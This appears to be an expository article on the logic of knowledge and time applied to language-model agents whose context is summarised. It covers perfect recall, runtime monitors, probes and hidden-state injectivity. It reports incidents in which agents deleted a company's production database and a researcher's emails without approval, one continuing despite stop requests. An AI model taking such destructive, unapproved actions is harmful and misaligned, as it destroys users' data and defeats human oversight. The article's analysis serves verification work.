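# Perfect recall and the timing of knowledge in language-model agents with limited context

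## Language-model agents, knowledge and time

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks using a large language model, a neural network that continues text. The model writes commands, and the program runs them and returns the results to the model as further text. These agents edit code, sort mailboxes and administer databases, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The rules people set for them often depend on what the agent knows. For example, an agent may pay a refund only if it knows that the charge was a duplicate, or delete a file only if it knows that a backup exists.

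Epistemic logic gives the word "knows" an exact meaning. Rendsvig and Symons (2019), in *Epistemic Logic*, date its formal study to a 1951 work by G. H. von Wright and its usual semantics to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists later combined it with temporal logic so that they could write formulas for what a machine in a network knows at each moment. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, describe a family of 96 such logics, which often share a notation but differ in their assumptions about the agents. Two such assumptions are perfect recall (roughly, the agent forgets nothing) and synchrony (the agent can always tell what time it is). The designer of a network protocol can often arrange for both, but a language-model agent may have neither when software cuts and summarises its limited context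 as it fills up.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model first assembles the input text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the local environment and the user's message. Sending the prompt to the model is one model call. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command that lists files. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and calls the model again. One pass through this loop is a step.

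Codex's requests are what Bolin calls stateless. Each request includes the conversation so far, so it does not rely on the server having stored earlier requests. For the model to use information from step 3 at step 40, that information must be in the prompt at step 40 or available through a tool. As long as the software only appends to the conversation, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and no information is lost.

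The prompt cannot keep growing forever, because the model has a context window, which is the largest input it can take in one call. The window is measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes. In Codex, the tokens of the reply count against the same limit. Hundreds of tool calls in one turn can fill the window. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the input with a shorter list of items that stands in for the conversation, which engineers call compaction. After compaction, the old prompt is no longer a prefix of the new one.

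Inside the model, every token position has a hidden state at every layer: a vector, typically of some thousands of numbers. In the models that drive agents, the vector at position t and layer ℓ depends only on the tokens up to and including t:

h(ℓ, t) = f_ℓ(x₁, …, x_t)

The vectors a language model computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can reuse computation from one call to the next only where the two prompts share an exact prefix, as Bolin notes. If a token near the beginning changes, the model has to recompute the vectors after it.

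Researchers try to read these vectors with probes. They collect hidden states for many statements they already know to be true or false and fit a small classifier, commonly σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are fitted weights, and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. They apply a probe to one position and one layer at a time, and the score may depend on which they choose.

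### Runs, points and the operator K

The standard formal model of knowledge in computer science needs only a few definitions, which Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, sets out compactly. A global state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one instant: the agent, its environment, messages in transit. A run r assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so amounts to one complete possible history. A system is a set R of runs. A point (r, t) is a run together with a time in it, and formulas are true or false at points. Each global state fixes the agent's local state, written r_a(t), which is everything the agent has available at that point. Two points with the same local state are indistinguishable to the agent. The clause for knowledge is then:

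(R, r, t) ⊨ Kφ if and only if (R, r′, t′) ⊨ φ for every point (r′, t′) of R with r′_a(t′) = r_a(t)

In words, the agent knows φ when φ is true at every point it cannot tell apart from the present one.

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, which is enough for K to satisfy the laws of the modal logic S5. Whatever the agent knows is true, since the actual point is among the points where φ must hold for the agent to know φ. The agent knows every consequence of what it knows, and it knows anything that holds at all points of the system. If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ, and if it does not know φ, it knows that it does not.

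These laws are far too strong to describe the psychology of a person or a neural network, and Moses does not offer them as psychology. On this account, an outside observer ascribes knowledge to a component, which need not compute anything. For example, a bedside lamp's switch in the OFF position "knows" that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark at every point of the system where the switch is off. K therefore measures the information that a local state carries. If a model's context contains a decisive sentence, the sentence's content counts as known under K even if the model ignores it.

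An analyst must supply two inputs to the clause, one of which is the set of runs, R. Moses imagines Alice sending Bob a message at time 1, which arrives at time 2. Whether Alice knows at time 2 that it has arrived depends on the other runs in R. She does not know if R contains runs in which messages get lost, but she does if delivery takes exactly one round in every run.

The other input is the local state. Moses's rule of thumb is to include the information that the agent may use when it decides what to do. Examples are the full contents of its memory at that instant or the whole sequence of events it has observed. The choice between these hardly matters for a machine that never erases anything, but it can determine whether an agent that does erase things knows a given fact. Some logics make the choice in the definition of K. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) and Bollig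 (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, both evaluate K over all histories of the same length with the same observations. Their definitions of "knows" therefore assume perfect recall and synchrony, regardless of the agent being modelled.

### A deletion at step 40

Take an agent that manages storage for a company. At step 3 the user tells it that database B is, and will remain, a test copy. The agent works on. At step 30 its context is nearly full and the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. At step 40 the user asks the agent to free some disk space, and it deletes B. The company has laid down one requirement, to hold at every point and for every database x:

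deletes(x) → K test(x)

The words "and will remain" ensure that B's status does not change between step 3 and step 40, so if the agent stops knowing it, the cause is in the agent.

Whether the agent knows at step 3 depends on the set of runs R. If the user's statements about databases are correct in every run, the agent knows from the moment the message enters its context. If R includes even one run in which the user mistakenly sends the same message about a live production database, and the rest of the local state matches, the agent never knows, even though the message is in its context. Suppose, then, that the user's statements about databases are always correct.

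If the summary keeps the sentence about B, the agent still knows at step 40 that B is a test database. Suppose the summary mentions B but omits its status. The agent then no longer knows that B is a test database if R contains another run in which B is a production database and the text at step 40 is identical, word for word. Such a run is usually easy to imagine, but R may not contain one. If the summariser always kept the label "production" and dropped only the label "test", a missing label would imply that B is a test database, and by the clause for K the agent would still know it. The choice of local state matters as much. A file of notes that contains the step-3 sentence preserves the agent's knowledge only if the analyst counts the file as part of the local state.

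A similar real case occurred in April 2026. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that an agent working for the software company PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion erased the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, though the founder later confirmed that the data had been recovered. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, where software is tested before release. If the guess had been right, nobody would have lost anything, but the agent would still have violated a requirement like the one above.

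### What a log of tool calls leaves open

The obvious way to check the requirement is to look at the record of what the agent did, and a growing body of work does this with temporal logic. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), each step adds a log entry with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step number. Formulas describe the sequence of entries. For example, a formula can require that every search eventually lead to a citation, or that every name in the final answer occur in some tool output. If a formula can be decided on an unfinished log, the software can block a call that would violate it before the call runs.

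In the database example, though, a history in which the summary kept the sentence and one in which it did not can have the same log, with identical tool calls, arguments and results up to and including delete(B). The agent knows at step 40 that B is a test copy only in the first history. Any formula about the log is either true of both histories or false of both, so none can express the requirement.

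The two histories diverge at step 30, where the contents of the summary differ, and a summary is not a tool call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) explicitly makes this kind of distinction. It keeps a full record of interface events, including the model's inputs, but its temporal operators count only the agent's actions. An input updates the available context without adding a position, so "next" means the next action.

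Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, come closer. They call an action supported if every fact it requires was established before it, and they count the task's context as evidence alongside tool results. The evidence must concern the right object. Reading the amount of one charge, for example, does not support refunding another, even when the amounts match. In their tests of ten combinations of model and software, agents judged a proposed action correctly in 78 to 98 per cent of cases, but when they had to gather the evidence and then take a single action, they met all the conditions in only 31 to 61 per cent. However, this definition does not distinguish evidence the agent still has from evidence it had and then lost. In both histories, the step-3 message precedes the deletion. Lin and colleagues also state that the observable trajectory does not establish what the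 model relied on.

A guard could also look up B's status just before the deletion. The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) allows this, because its rules can query the state of a tool at runtime. Such a guard protects the data, which may be all the company wants, but it tests only whether B is a test copy. A failed check proves that the agent did not know B was a test copy, since knowledge implies truth, but an agent that merely guessed correctly would still pass.

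The general reason is that, by the clause for K, whether Kφ holds at a point depends on R and on the agent's local state there. We can tell from a log whether Kφ holds only if R is fixed and the log determines enough of that local state. Even a complete transcript, including the summary, is not enough until we specify which other runs are possible.

### Probe scores and the model's own account

If the log does not record the agent's information, a researcher might examine the model's internal states or prompt it to assess itself. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses probes to estimate whether a model's internal states encode its need for a tool, and compares the results with the model's actual tool calls. It separately examines how those calls change when a prompt asks the model to assess itself. The "knowing" in its title refers to a probe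 reading, not to K.

The database example shows how a probe's score can differ from knowledge. Let the local state be the text in the context, and suppose that at step 40 the agent does not know that B is a test copy. Then R contains another point with exactly the same text at which B is a production database. The same model computes the same hidden states from the same text, apart from small numerical differences, so a probe returns the same score at both points. Any verdict about B based on that score is therefore wrong at one of them. A high score may reflect a plausible guess, perhaps from the database's name, but it cannot supply information that the text lacks. The probe's score at the chosen position may also be low even though the context contains the sentence about B and K therefore holds.

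The model's own statements are a third, separate thing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that it trashed and archived hundreds of them. Yue said her large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the instruction had been given only in the chat. She also told the agent to stop, more than once, and it carried on, which the loss of the first instruction does not explain. Afterwards she reminded it that she had asked it not to act without approval, and asked whether it remembered. "Yes, I remember," it replied. Her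 reminder had just put the instruction back into the context, so the reply is not evidence of what the context held while the agent was removing the emails.

### As of when, and from which memories

Her exchange with the agent depends on when the agent knows something, which the company's requirement doesn't specify either. At step 3 the agent knows that B is a test copy. The deletion happens at step 40, which has several stages. The model reads a prompt of perhaps many thousands of tokens, may write some reasoning, then writes the name of the deletion tool, and finally writes the name of the database. "Knows when it deletes" could refer to any of these points.

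*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) approaches timing from an auditor's perspective, asking what an agent believed when it made a decision. It proposes storing two times with each fact, when the fact holds in the world and when the system recorded it. An auditor can then tell whether the world changed after the decision or someone later corrected the record. At step 40, the sentence about database B is no longer in the text the model works from, but neither time has changed, because the fact still holds and the system did record it at step 3. The scheme's knowledge operator depends on what the system had recorded by a given time, so the agent would still count as knowing the fact.

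So the requirement also needs to specify which memories count towards what the agent knows. If everything it has ever read counts, the deletion is permissible whatever the summary left out, but if only the text it has at step 40 counts, the same deletion is a breach, because the summary dropped B's status. In a logic with perfect recall built into K, everything the agent has read counts.

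## What perfect recall requires

Halpern and colleagues define perfect recall in terms of the local states an agent has passed through. List the agent's local states in run r from time 0 to time t, and drop consecutive repetitions. The result is its local-state sequence at the point (r, t). If the states from time 0 to time 4 are l, l, l′, l, l, for example, the sequence is l, l′, l. The agent has perfect recall in a system R if the following holds for all points (r, t) and (r′, t′) of R:

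if r_a(t) = r′_a(t′), then the agent has the same local-state sequence at (r, t) and at (r′, t′)

If an agent has perfect recall, an observer who knows the system and sees only the agent's present state can list every state the agent has been in, in order. *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall* (van der Meyden, 1994) describes this condition as the requirement that each processor's state include a record of all its previous states.

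The definition ignores consecutive repetitions because an agent can sense that something has happened only when its local state changes, as Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. In the lecture slides *Properties of Knowledge and Time*, van der Meyden compares the sequence of states a a a b b a a c c … with one that goes a b a, stays in a for a long time, then moves to c. Both reduce to a, b, a, c. An agent can therefore have perfect recall without knowing how long it has been waiting.

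The condition also depends on what the analyst puts into the local state. An agent trivially has perfect recall if its local state never changes. In a more useful example from Fagin and colleagues, a sender and a receiver change state only when a message first arrives. Neither can tell how many messages it has sent or received, but both have perfect recall because they retain everything their states ever encoded.

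### Matching earlier moments

An equivalent form of the definition is often easier to work with. For all points with r_a(t) = r′_a(t′):

for every u ≤ t there is some u′ ≤ t′ with r_a(u) = r′_a(u′)

Perfect recall requires that if the agent cannot tell two points apart, then for every earlier moment of one run, there is an earlier moment of the other that the agent could not have told apart from it.

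The original definition implies this one. If the two local-state sequences are the same, the state at time u occurs in the other run's sequence, and u′ can be any time at which it occurs.

The converse is less obvious, because matching moments seem to settle only which states occurred, not their order. The condition also constrains order because it applies to every pair of indistinguishable points. Suppose the agent goes through a, b, c in one run and b, a, c in another. Every state has a counterpart when we compare the final moments, but the condition fails when we compare the moments at which the agent is in b. The agent has already been in a in the first run, while it starts in b in the second.

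Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, gives a general proof by induction on t + t′. The proof first trims both histories so that each ends just as the agent enters the shared present state s. (If one history begins in s, the matching condition forces the other to begin there too.) Let x and y be the states just before s in the first and second runs. By the matching condition, x also occurs before s in the second run. By the induction hypothesis, the sequence ending in x is then an initial part of the sequence ending in y. The same argument with the runs exchanged shows that the sequence ending in y is an initial part of the one ending in x, so the two are identical and remain so when s is added to both.

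### Two kinds of memory

Witzel connects these definitions with two intuitions about what it means not to lose information. The first is that the agent remembers its own epistemic states, so it can rule out any history that would have taken it through a different series of them. The second is that the agent remembers which histories it has excluded, so any history it considers possible after an event must extend one it considered possible before.

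Once the storage agent has read the user's message at step 3, it can exclude every history in which database B is in production. If it has perfect recall, it can still exclude all of them at step 40.

The two intuitions agree for K as defined here, because indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. They can disagree about belief, where an agent may be wrong. Witzel describes an agent that is mistakenly certain that two events have just occurred. The history it now believes in continues one it considered possible earlier, so the agent has been consistent about which histories it excludes. But if the two events had occurred, its previous epistemic state would have been different from its actual one, and an agent that remembered its epistemic states would notice. Anyone writing a specification about an agent's beliefs rather than its knowledge therefore has to decide which kind of memory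 to require.

### What an agent with perfect recall can still stop knowing

An agent with perfect recall can stop knowing something it once knew. Fagin and colleagues explain why Kφ → □Kφ fails for such an agent, where □φ means that φ holds now and at every later time. A known fact can stop being true. For example, an agent with a clock knows at time 0 that it is time 0, but a moment later it does not. Ignorance can also end. By the laws of S5, an agent that does not know p knows that it does not know p. When it learns p, it loses that piece of knowledge, because it cannot know something false.

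What does persist is knowledge of what will always hold. Halpern and colleagues call this axiom KT1 and credit its first discussion to Ladner and Reif:

K□φ → □Kφ

For the proof, suppose the agent knows at (r, t) that φ will always hold (□φ), and let (r, v) be any later point of the same run. Take any point (r′, v′) that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, v). By the matching form of perfect recall, r′ has a moment u′ ≤ v′ that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, t). Since the agent knows □φ at (r, t), □φ is true at (r′, u′), and so φ is true at (r′, v′). Since (r′, v′) was arbitrary, the agent knows φ at (r, v).

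KT1 applies to database B because the user said that it would remain a test copy.

Logicians call a formula stable if, once true, it stays true. An agent with perfect recall that knows a stable formula φ will continue to know it. Claims about the past are the standard example, because once a user has said something, it will always be true that the user said it.

In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) apply this to fault detection. In one example, an observer watches a signal that is on at every step except the one at which a fault occurs. With perfect recall, the observer knows from that step on that there has been a fault. A memoryless observer, whose state is only the current reading, also knows at that step but loses the knowledge when the signal comes back. In another example, the fault leaves the signal unchanged, so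 the observer never knows about it, even with perfect recall.

### The stronger axiom

KT1 holds in every system with perfect recall, but with KT1 as the only axiom linking knowledge and time, the usual laws of each are not enough to prove every formula valid under perfect recall. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that they would be, and van der Meyden disproved the conjecture. *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic* (Bucheli, 2015) therefore labels KT1 "notquitepr", where "pr" stands for perfect recall.

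The axiom that does suffice is KT3:

Kφ₁ ∧ ○(Kφ₂ ∧ ¬Kφ₃) → L(Kφ₁ U (Kφ₂ U ¬φ₃))

Here ○ means "at the next moment", α U β means that α holds until β does, and Lφ, short for ¬K¬φ, means that the agent considers φ possible.

Suppose that the agent knows φ₁ now, and that at the next moment it knows φ₂ but not φ₃. Then some run r′ must contain a point that the agent cannot distinguish from that next moment and at which φ₃ is false. Because the agent has perfect recall, it must have passed through the same states in r′ as in the actual run. So r′ contains a moment that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, at which it knows φ₁. It then knows φ₂ until φ₃ is false. (If the agent's state does not change between now and the next moment, the point where φ₃ is false is itself indistinguishable from the present, and the formula is true at once.) The agent therefore already considers such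 a course of events possible, so any doubt it has at the next moment must come from a history it has not excluded now.

KT1 is a special case of KT3. If φ₁ and φ₂ are trivial truths, KT3 reduces to the condition that an agent that knows now that φ₃ will always hold will know φ₃ at the next moment. Substituting □φ for φ₃ shows that an agent that knows □φ now will know □φ at the next moment and, by repetition, at every later moment.

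Halpern and colleagues also give a shorter axiom for languages that can refer to the past. Let α S β mean that α has held ever since β did. Then:

(Kφ) S (Kψ) → K((Kφ) S (Kψ))

If an agent with perfect recall has known φ ever since a time when it knew ψ, it knows that it has. In synchronous systems, an axiom simpler than KT3 is enough to express perfect recall, even without past-time operators.

### A system with two runs

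A system of two runs can show what happens without perfect recall. In run r, database B is a test copy, and in run r′ it is in production. The agent reads the user's message at time 0. From time 1 on, its whole local state is a summary that omits what the user said.

| | Run r | Run r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Status of B at all times | test copy | production |
| Local state at time 0 | "B is, and will remain, a test copy." | "B is, and will remain, in production." |
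| Local state at times 1, 2, 3, … | "The user told me the status of B." | "The user told me the status of B." |
| K test(B) at time 0 | true | false |
| K test(B) from time 1 | false | false |

At time 0 of run r, the agent's local state occurs nowhere else in the system, so K□test(B) is true, that is, the agent knows that B is and will always be a test copy. At time 1 it can no longer distinguish r from r′, so K test(B) is false. This makes □K test(B) false at time 0, so KT1 fails. The agent also doesn't meet the definition of perfect recall, because it reaches the same state at time 1 in both runs from different states. Adding the time to each local state would not help, because the agent's states in the two runs would still match at each time from 1 onwards.

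The laws of S5 all still hold. At time 1 the agent does not know that B is a test copy, and it knows that it does not know, because it lacks this knowledge at every point where it has the same summary. It also knows that it has forgotten something. In both runs it knew B's status at time 0 and no longer does, so "I once knew which it was, and now I don't" is true at every point the agent considers possible.

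Halpern and colleagues prove that if we assume nothing about the agents' memory, the valid formulas are exactly those that follow from the S5 laws of knowledge and the laws of time, with no axiom connecting the two. Requiring synchrony, or the same initial state in every run, adds no valid formulas in the language they use.

A specification can therefore look sound when its temporal inferences are not. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the storage agent satisfies deletes(B) → K test(B). The proof starts from the premise that the agent knows at step 3 that B will always be a test copy. By KT1, the agent still knows at step 40 that B is a test copy, so it may delete B. Each step is correct in a logic of perfect recall, but the conclusion may be false if the summary at step 30 omitted B's status. Testing the S5 laws against the agent would not reveal the mistake, because they hold whether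 or not the agent forgets.

### Why a finite context is not enough

If an agent has perfect recall, its local state determines the sequence of local states it has gone through. Fagin and colleagues observe that the agent therefore needs at least as many local states as there are possible sequences. Halpern and colleagues conclude that perfect recall in general requires an unbounded number of local states.

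In any run, an agent's local-state sequence gets longer every time its state changes. If the agent returned to a state it had left, that state would correspond to two sequences of different lengths, which perfect recall forbids. An agent with perfect recall could therefore never have the sequence l, l′, l that illustrated the definition above. To have perfect recall, an agent with N possible local states can change state at most N − 1 times in a run, after which it must stay in the same state forever or forget.

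If the text in the context window is the agent's whole local state, N is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The states are the possible contexts. With a vocabulary of v tokens and a window of w tokens, there are v + v² + … + v^w of them. For GPT-3, the paper puts the number of possible transitions between contexts at about 10^9632. Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that if only b words can sensibly follow any given word, the number of realistic contexts is nearer v·b^(w−1), which is far smaller but still enormous.

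No agent will ever run through that many contexts, so the bound on N matters little by itself. In practice, perfect recall fails much sooner, because different histories end up in the same context. For example, Zekri and colleagues train a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which makes 14 possible contexts. When the window is full, the model has to delete the first token to add another. If it then adds a 0, the contexts 011 and 111 both become 110. If both histories can occur, perfect recall has failed at the first deletion, after the model has visited only four of its 14 contexts.

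We can also estimate how many steps of perfect recall a real context window could support. Suppose each step of a task returns a tool result that could be any string of 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of v tokens, there are v^(500n) possible histories after n steps. A 200,000-token window has roughly v^200,000 possible contexts, and perfect recall requires a different context for each history, so n can be at most 400. Summarising cannot raise this limit, because with more steps some histories would have to share a context. Real tool results are much more predictable than random strings, so an efficient encoding could cover more steps, but the space needed still grows with the amount of new information while the window size is fixed.

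Perfect recall can be a reasonable assumption over short runs. The agent has it as long as software only appends to the context and the text shows where each addition begins. Writing about systems in general, Fagin and colleagues consider the assumption typically unreasonable over long periods but often acceptable over short ones. They suggest first analysing a system with perfect recall, then asking how much can be forgotten before the analysis no longer holds.

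### No learning

A condition called no learning is perfect recall with the direction of time reversed. If an agent cannot distinguish two points, it must go through the same sequence of local states from then on in both runs, again ignoring repetitions. If it considers a run possible now, it will consider that run possible at all later times.

The agent in the two-run system above satisfies this condition even though it forgets, because r and r′ remain indistinguishable once the summary has made them so. If the order is reversed, the agent starts with the uninformative summary, reads the user's full message at time 1, and keeps that message as its state from then on. This agent has perfect recall, and it learns.

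Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of no learning to blindfold games, in which a player follows a fixed plan without seeing what happens. They also point out that no learning is not quite the mirror image of perfect recall, because changing "earlier" to "later" in the matching form of perfect recall gives a weaker condition. For instance, suppose an agent goes through a, b, c, b, c, … in one run and a, c, b, c, b, … in another. Every later state in one run also occurs later in the other, but the sequences differ. The proof for perfect recall uses induction from the first moment of a history, and these runs have no last moment from which a reversed induction could start.

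A language-model agent that reads files and tool results learns constantly, so the assumption called "no learning" fits it poorly. If the agent also forgets, it lacks perfect recall as well, and an analyst who knows nothing more about it can rely only on the laws that govern knowledge and time separately.

### The computational cost

Reasoning about knowledge also takes far more computation with perfect recall. Halpern and colleagues summarise known results on the validity problem, which is to decide whether a formula is true at every point of every system in a given class. With one agent and no assumption about its memory, an algorithm needs space polynomial in the length of the formula (PSPACE). With perfect recall, the bound for one agent is double-exponential time.

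With two or more agents, the validity problem remains in PSPACE without assumptions about memory, but perfect recall makes it nonelementary. This means that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), bounds the running time for all formulas. The height of the tower depends on how often the formula switches between agents, as in "agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows p". If the language can also express common knowledge (everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on), then under perfect recall no algorithm can decide validity and no complete axiom system exists. Without perfect recall, validity in this language can be decided in exponential time.

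A related problem is model checking, which means deciding whether a particular system satisfies a formula. Bollig notes that it is PSPACE-complete for ordinary linear temporal logic and in general nonelementary once the logic includes knowledge with perfect recall. The extra complexity comes from tracking every state the system could be in, given everything the agent has observed. A system with n states has 2^n possible sets of states, and reasoning about what one agent knows about another's knowledge requires sets of such sets.

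Model checking under synchronous perfect recall is easier when a specification never nests one agent's knowledge inside another's, as with the storage agent's requirement. Bollig and colleagues prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete for such specifications, meaning it can require memory exponential in the size of the input. Their logic can refer to the past and set time limits, but the problem is EXPSPACE-hard even with one agent, a single K and no time limits.

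## What counts as the agent's state

To check a language-model agent for perfect recall, an analyst first has to define its local state. That state could include the log of the whole session that the software keeps on disk, the text the model receives, the vectors it computes from that text, and, for some agents, a searchable store of saved notes. In the database example, the summary at step 30 omits B's status, so whether the agent still knows at step 40 that B is a test copy depends on which of these the analyst includes.

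### Five candidates

Suppose the software or the model computes one state, s′, from another, s. Any two points with the same s then have the same s′, so if φ is true at every point that shares the present s′, it is also true at every point that shares the present s. An agent with local state s therefore knows at least as much as it would with local state s′. The software assembles the text of a call from the session log, and the model computes its vectors from that text. The agent therefore knows at least as much if its local state is the log as it would if its state were the text, and at least as much with the text as with the vectors.

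The table assumes that in some run of R, B is in production and the text at step 40 is exactly the same.

| Local state | Who can observe it | Perfect recall | K test(B) at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stored log | whoever runs the agent software | yes | true |
| Text in the current call | the agent's developer and the model's provider | until the first rewrite | false |
| Stored attention keys and values | whoever runs the model | as for the text, if recomputed after each rewrite | false |
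| Hidden state at one position | whoever runs the model | at best as for the text | false |
| Text plus searchable store | the developer and anyone with access to the store | only if the store keeps everything | true if the store holds the sentence |

The log has perfect recall because nothing is ever removed from it, but the model does not work from the log. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory* that agents such as Codex and Claude Code often keep the full transcript, but after a compaction they send the model only the compacted text and whatever follows it. Going back to the transcript each time would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Moses's rule of thumb counts only what the agent may use in deciding what to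 do. By that rule, the log is the local state of an auditor rather than of the model, and the auditor does know at step 40 that B is a test copy.

The text in the current call fits the rule best because the model computes its reply from that text. The developer can save every call, so this state is easy to inspect later.

In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, every layer computes a key vector and a value vector at each token position. In an operation called attention, a later position compares a vector of its own with the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to the closer matches. This carries information forward through the text. The software that runs the model stores the keys and values so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Most agent developers never see them because, as Tirmazi and colleagues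 point out, these developers reach the model through a hosted service, cannot modify a proprietary model, or switch between several models.

After the compaction at step 30, the model computes new keys and values for the changed text, and these contain no information about B's status. Some systems, however, save memory by dropping the keys and values of selected tokens and keeping those of later tokens. The model computed the later keys and values while the dropped tokens were still present, so above the first layer they may carry information from the dropped tokens. The stored vectors could then differ between two histories that leave the same surviving tokens, and the agent might know B's status although no surviving token mentions it.

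A probe reads the hidden state at one position, and a state from before the sentence about B cannot reflect that sentence. The state at the last position depends on the entire text, but it is less obvious whether one vector can retain all of it.

If a searchable store counts as part of the local state, the agent knows B's status as soon as the store holds the sentence, even if it never searches. Oddly, when a colleague edits the store, the agent's local state also changes at once, and by the clause for K the agent may know about the edit before reading anything. The alternative is to treat the store as part of the environment, like a file on disk, and a search result as an observation. The agent then knows B's status only when the result enters its text. This is the better choice for a requirement about deletions, because it does not excuse an agent that deletes a database without looking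 at the note.

### Recall while text is only appended

Take the text as the local state. Between compactions, the text of the agents that Tirmazi and colleagues describe only grows. Suppose that in every run:

- until the first rewrite, the software only adds text at the end;
- a marker, which cannot occur inside a message or tool result, shows where each addition begins;
- every text after a rewrite contains a sign that a rewrite has happened.

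Then the condition for perfect recall holds at every point before the first rewrite.

For the proof, let (r, t) be such a point, let c be the text there, and let (r′, t′) be any point with the same text. Since c contains no sign of a rewrite, r′ has had no rewrite by time t′ either. In both runs, every earlier text is therefore a prefix of c, and the markers show where each one ended. The prefixes of c that end just before a marker, listed from shortest to longest and followed by c itself, form the local-state sequence at both points, so the two sequences are the same.

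The markers matter because an agent that receives "ab" in one addition and an agent that receives "a" and then "b" reach the same text through different sequences of states. If time advances with every token, the markers are unnecessary, since every prefix of c is then a past state.

A fixed label at the head of every summary also prevents compaction in one run from breaking perfect recall in another. Without the label, a summary in one run could read exactly like an untouched conversation in another. The agent with the untouched conversation would have lost nothing, but it would still fail the condition for perfect recall because its text would no longer determine what came before.

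The condition holds for the storage agent through step 29, so an engineer can rely on KT1 up to that step but not at step 40.

### Can one hidden state fix the whole text?

Several parts of a transformer lose information when taken alone. Attention averages many vectors into one, and normalisation discards a vector's overall scale. It would be natural to expect that many different texts lead to the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost every setting of the model's parameters they do not. Let h(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, for a model with parameters θ. With probability one over the random choice of initial parameters, for all prompts up to a fixed length:

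if s ≠ s′, then h(s; θ) ≠ h(s′; θ)

A function with this property is called injective. If the property holds for the texts that occur in R, the last hidden state separates exactly the same points as the text does. K then gives the same result for both, so the perfect recall that holds for the text before the first rewrite also holds for the hidden state.

The proof fixes two different prompts and looks at the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the parameters:

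g(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

The model is built from operations such as multiplication, exponentials and division by quantities that never reach zero, so g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. One parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token, one can switch off the rest of the network, so that the last hidden state is just the token's vector plus its position's vector, and choose these vectors so that the sums differ. Otherwise, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ.

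There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and so finitely many pairs, which means the set of parameter settings at which some pair collides still has measure zero. Initial parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, fall outside that set with probability one.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is also real-analytic and, outside a set of measure zero, locally invertible, so it cannot flatten a region of parameter space that has volume onto a set that has none. The parameters therefore still follow a distribution with a density after each step, which gives probability zero to the set where collisions occur. The argument also covers training on small batches.

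Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately. For example, if two tokens in the vocabulary have exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input), swapping one for the other doesn't change any hidden state.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, compared the last hidden states of all pairs (about 5 billion), and found no collisions. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the results. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models.

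### What finite precision changes

The theorem assumes that parameters and hidden states are real numbers with unlimited precision, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits. A vector with d components of b bits each can hold at most d·b bits, as *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) notes in a proof about models with a fixed-size state.

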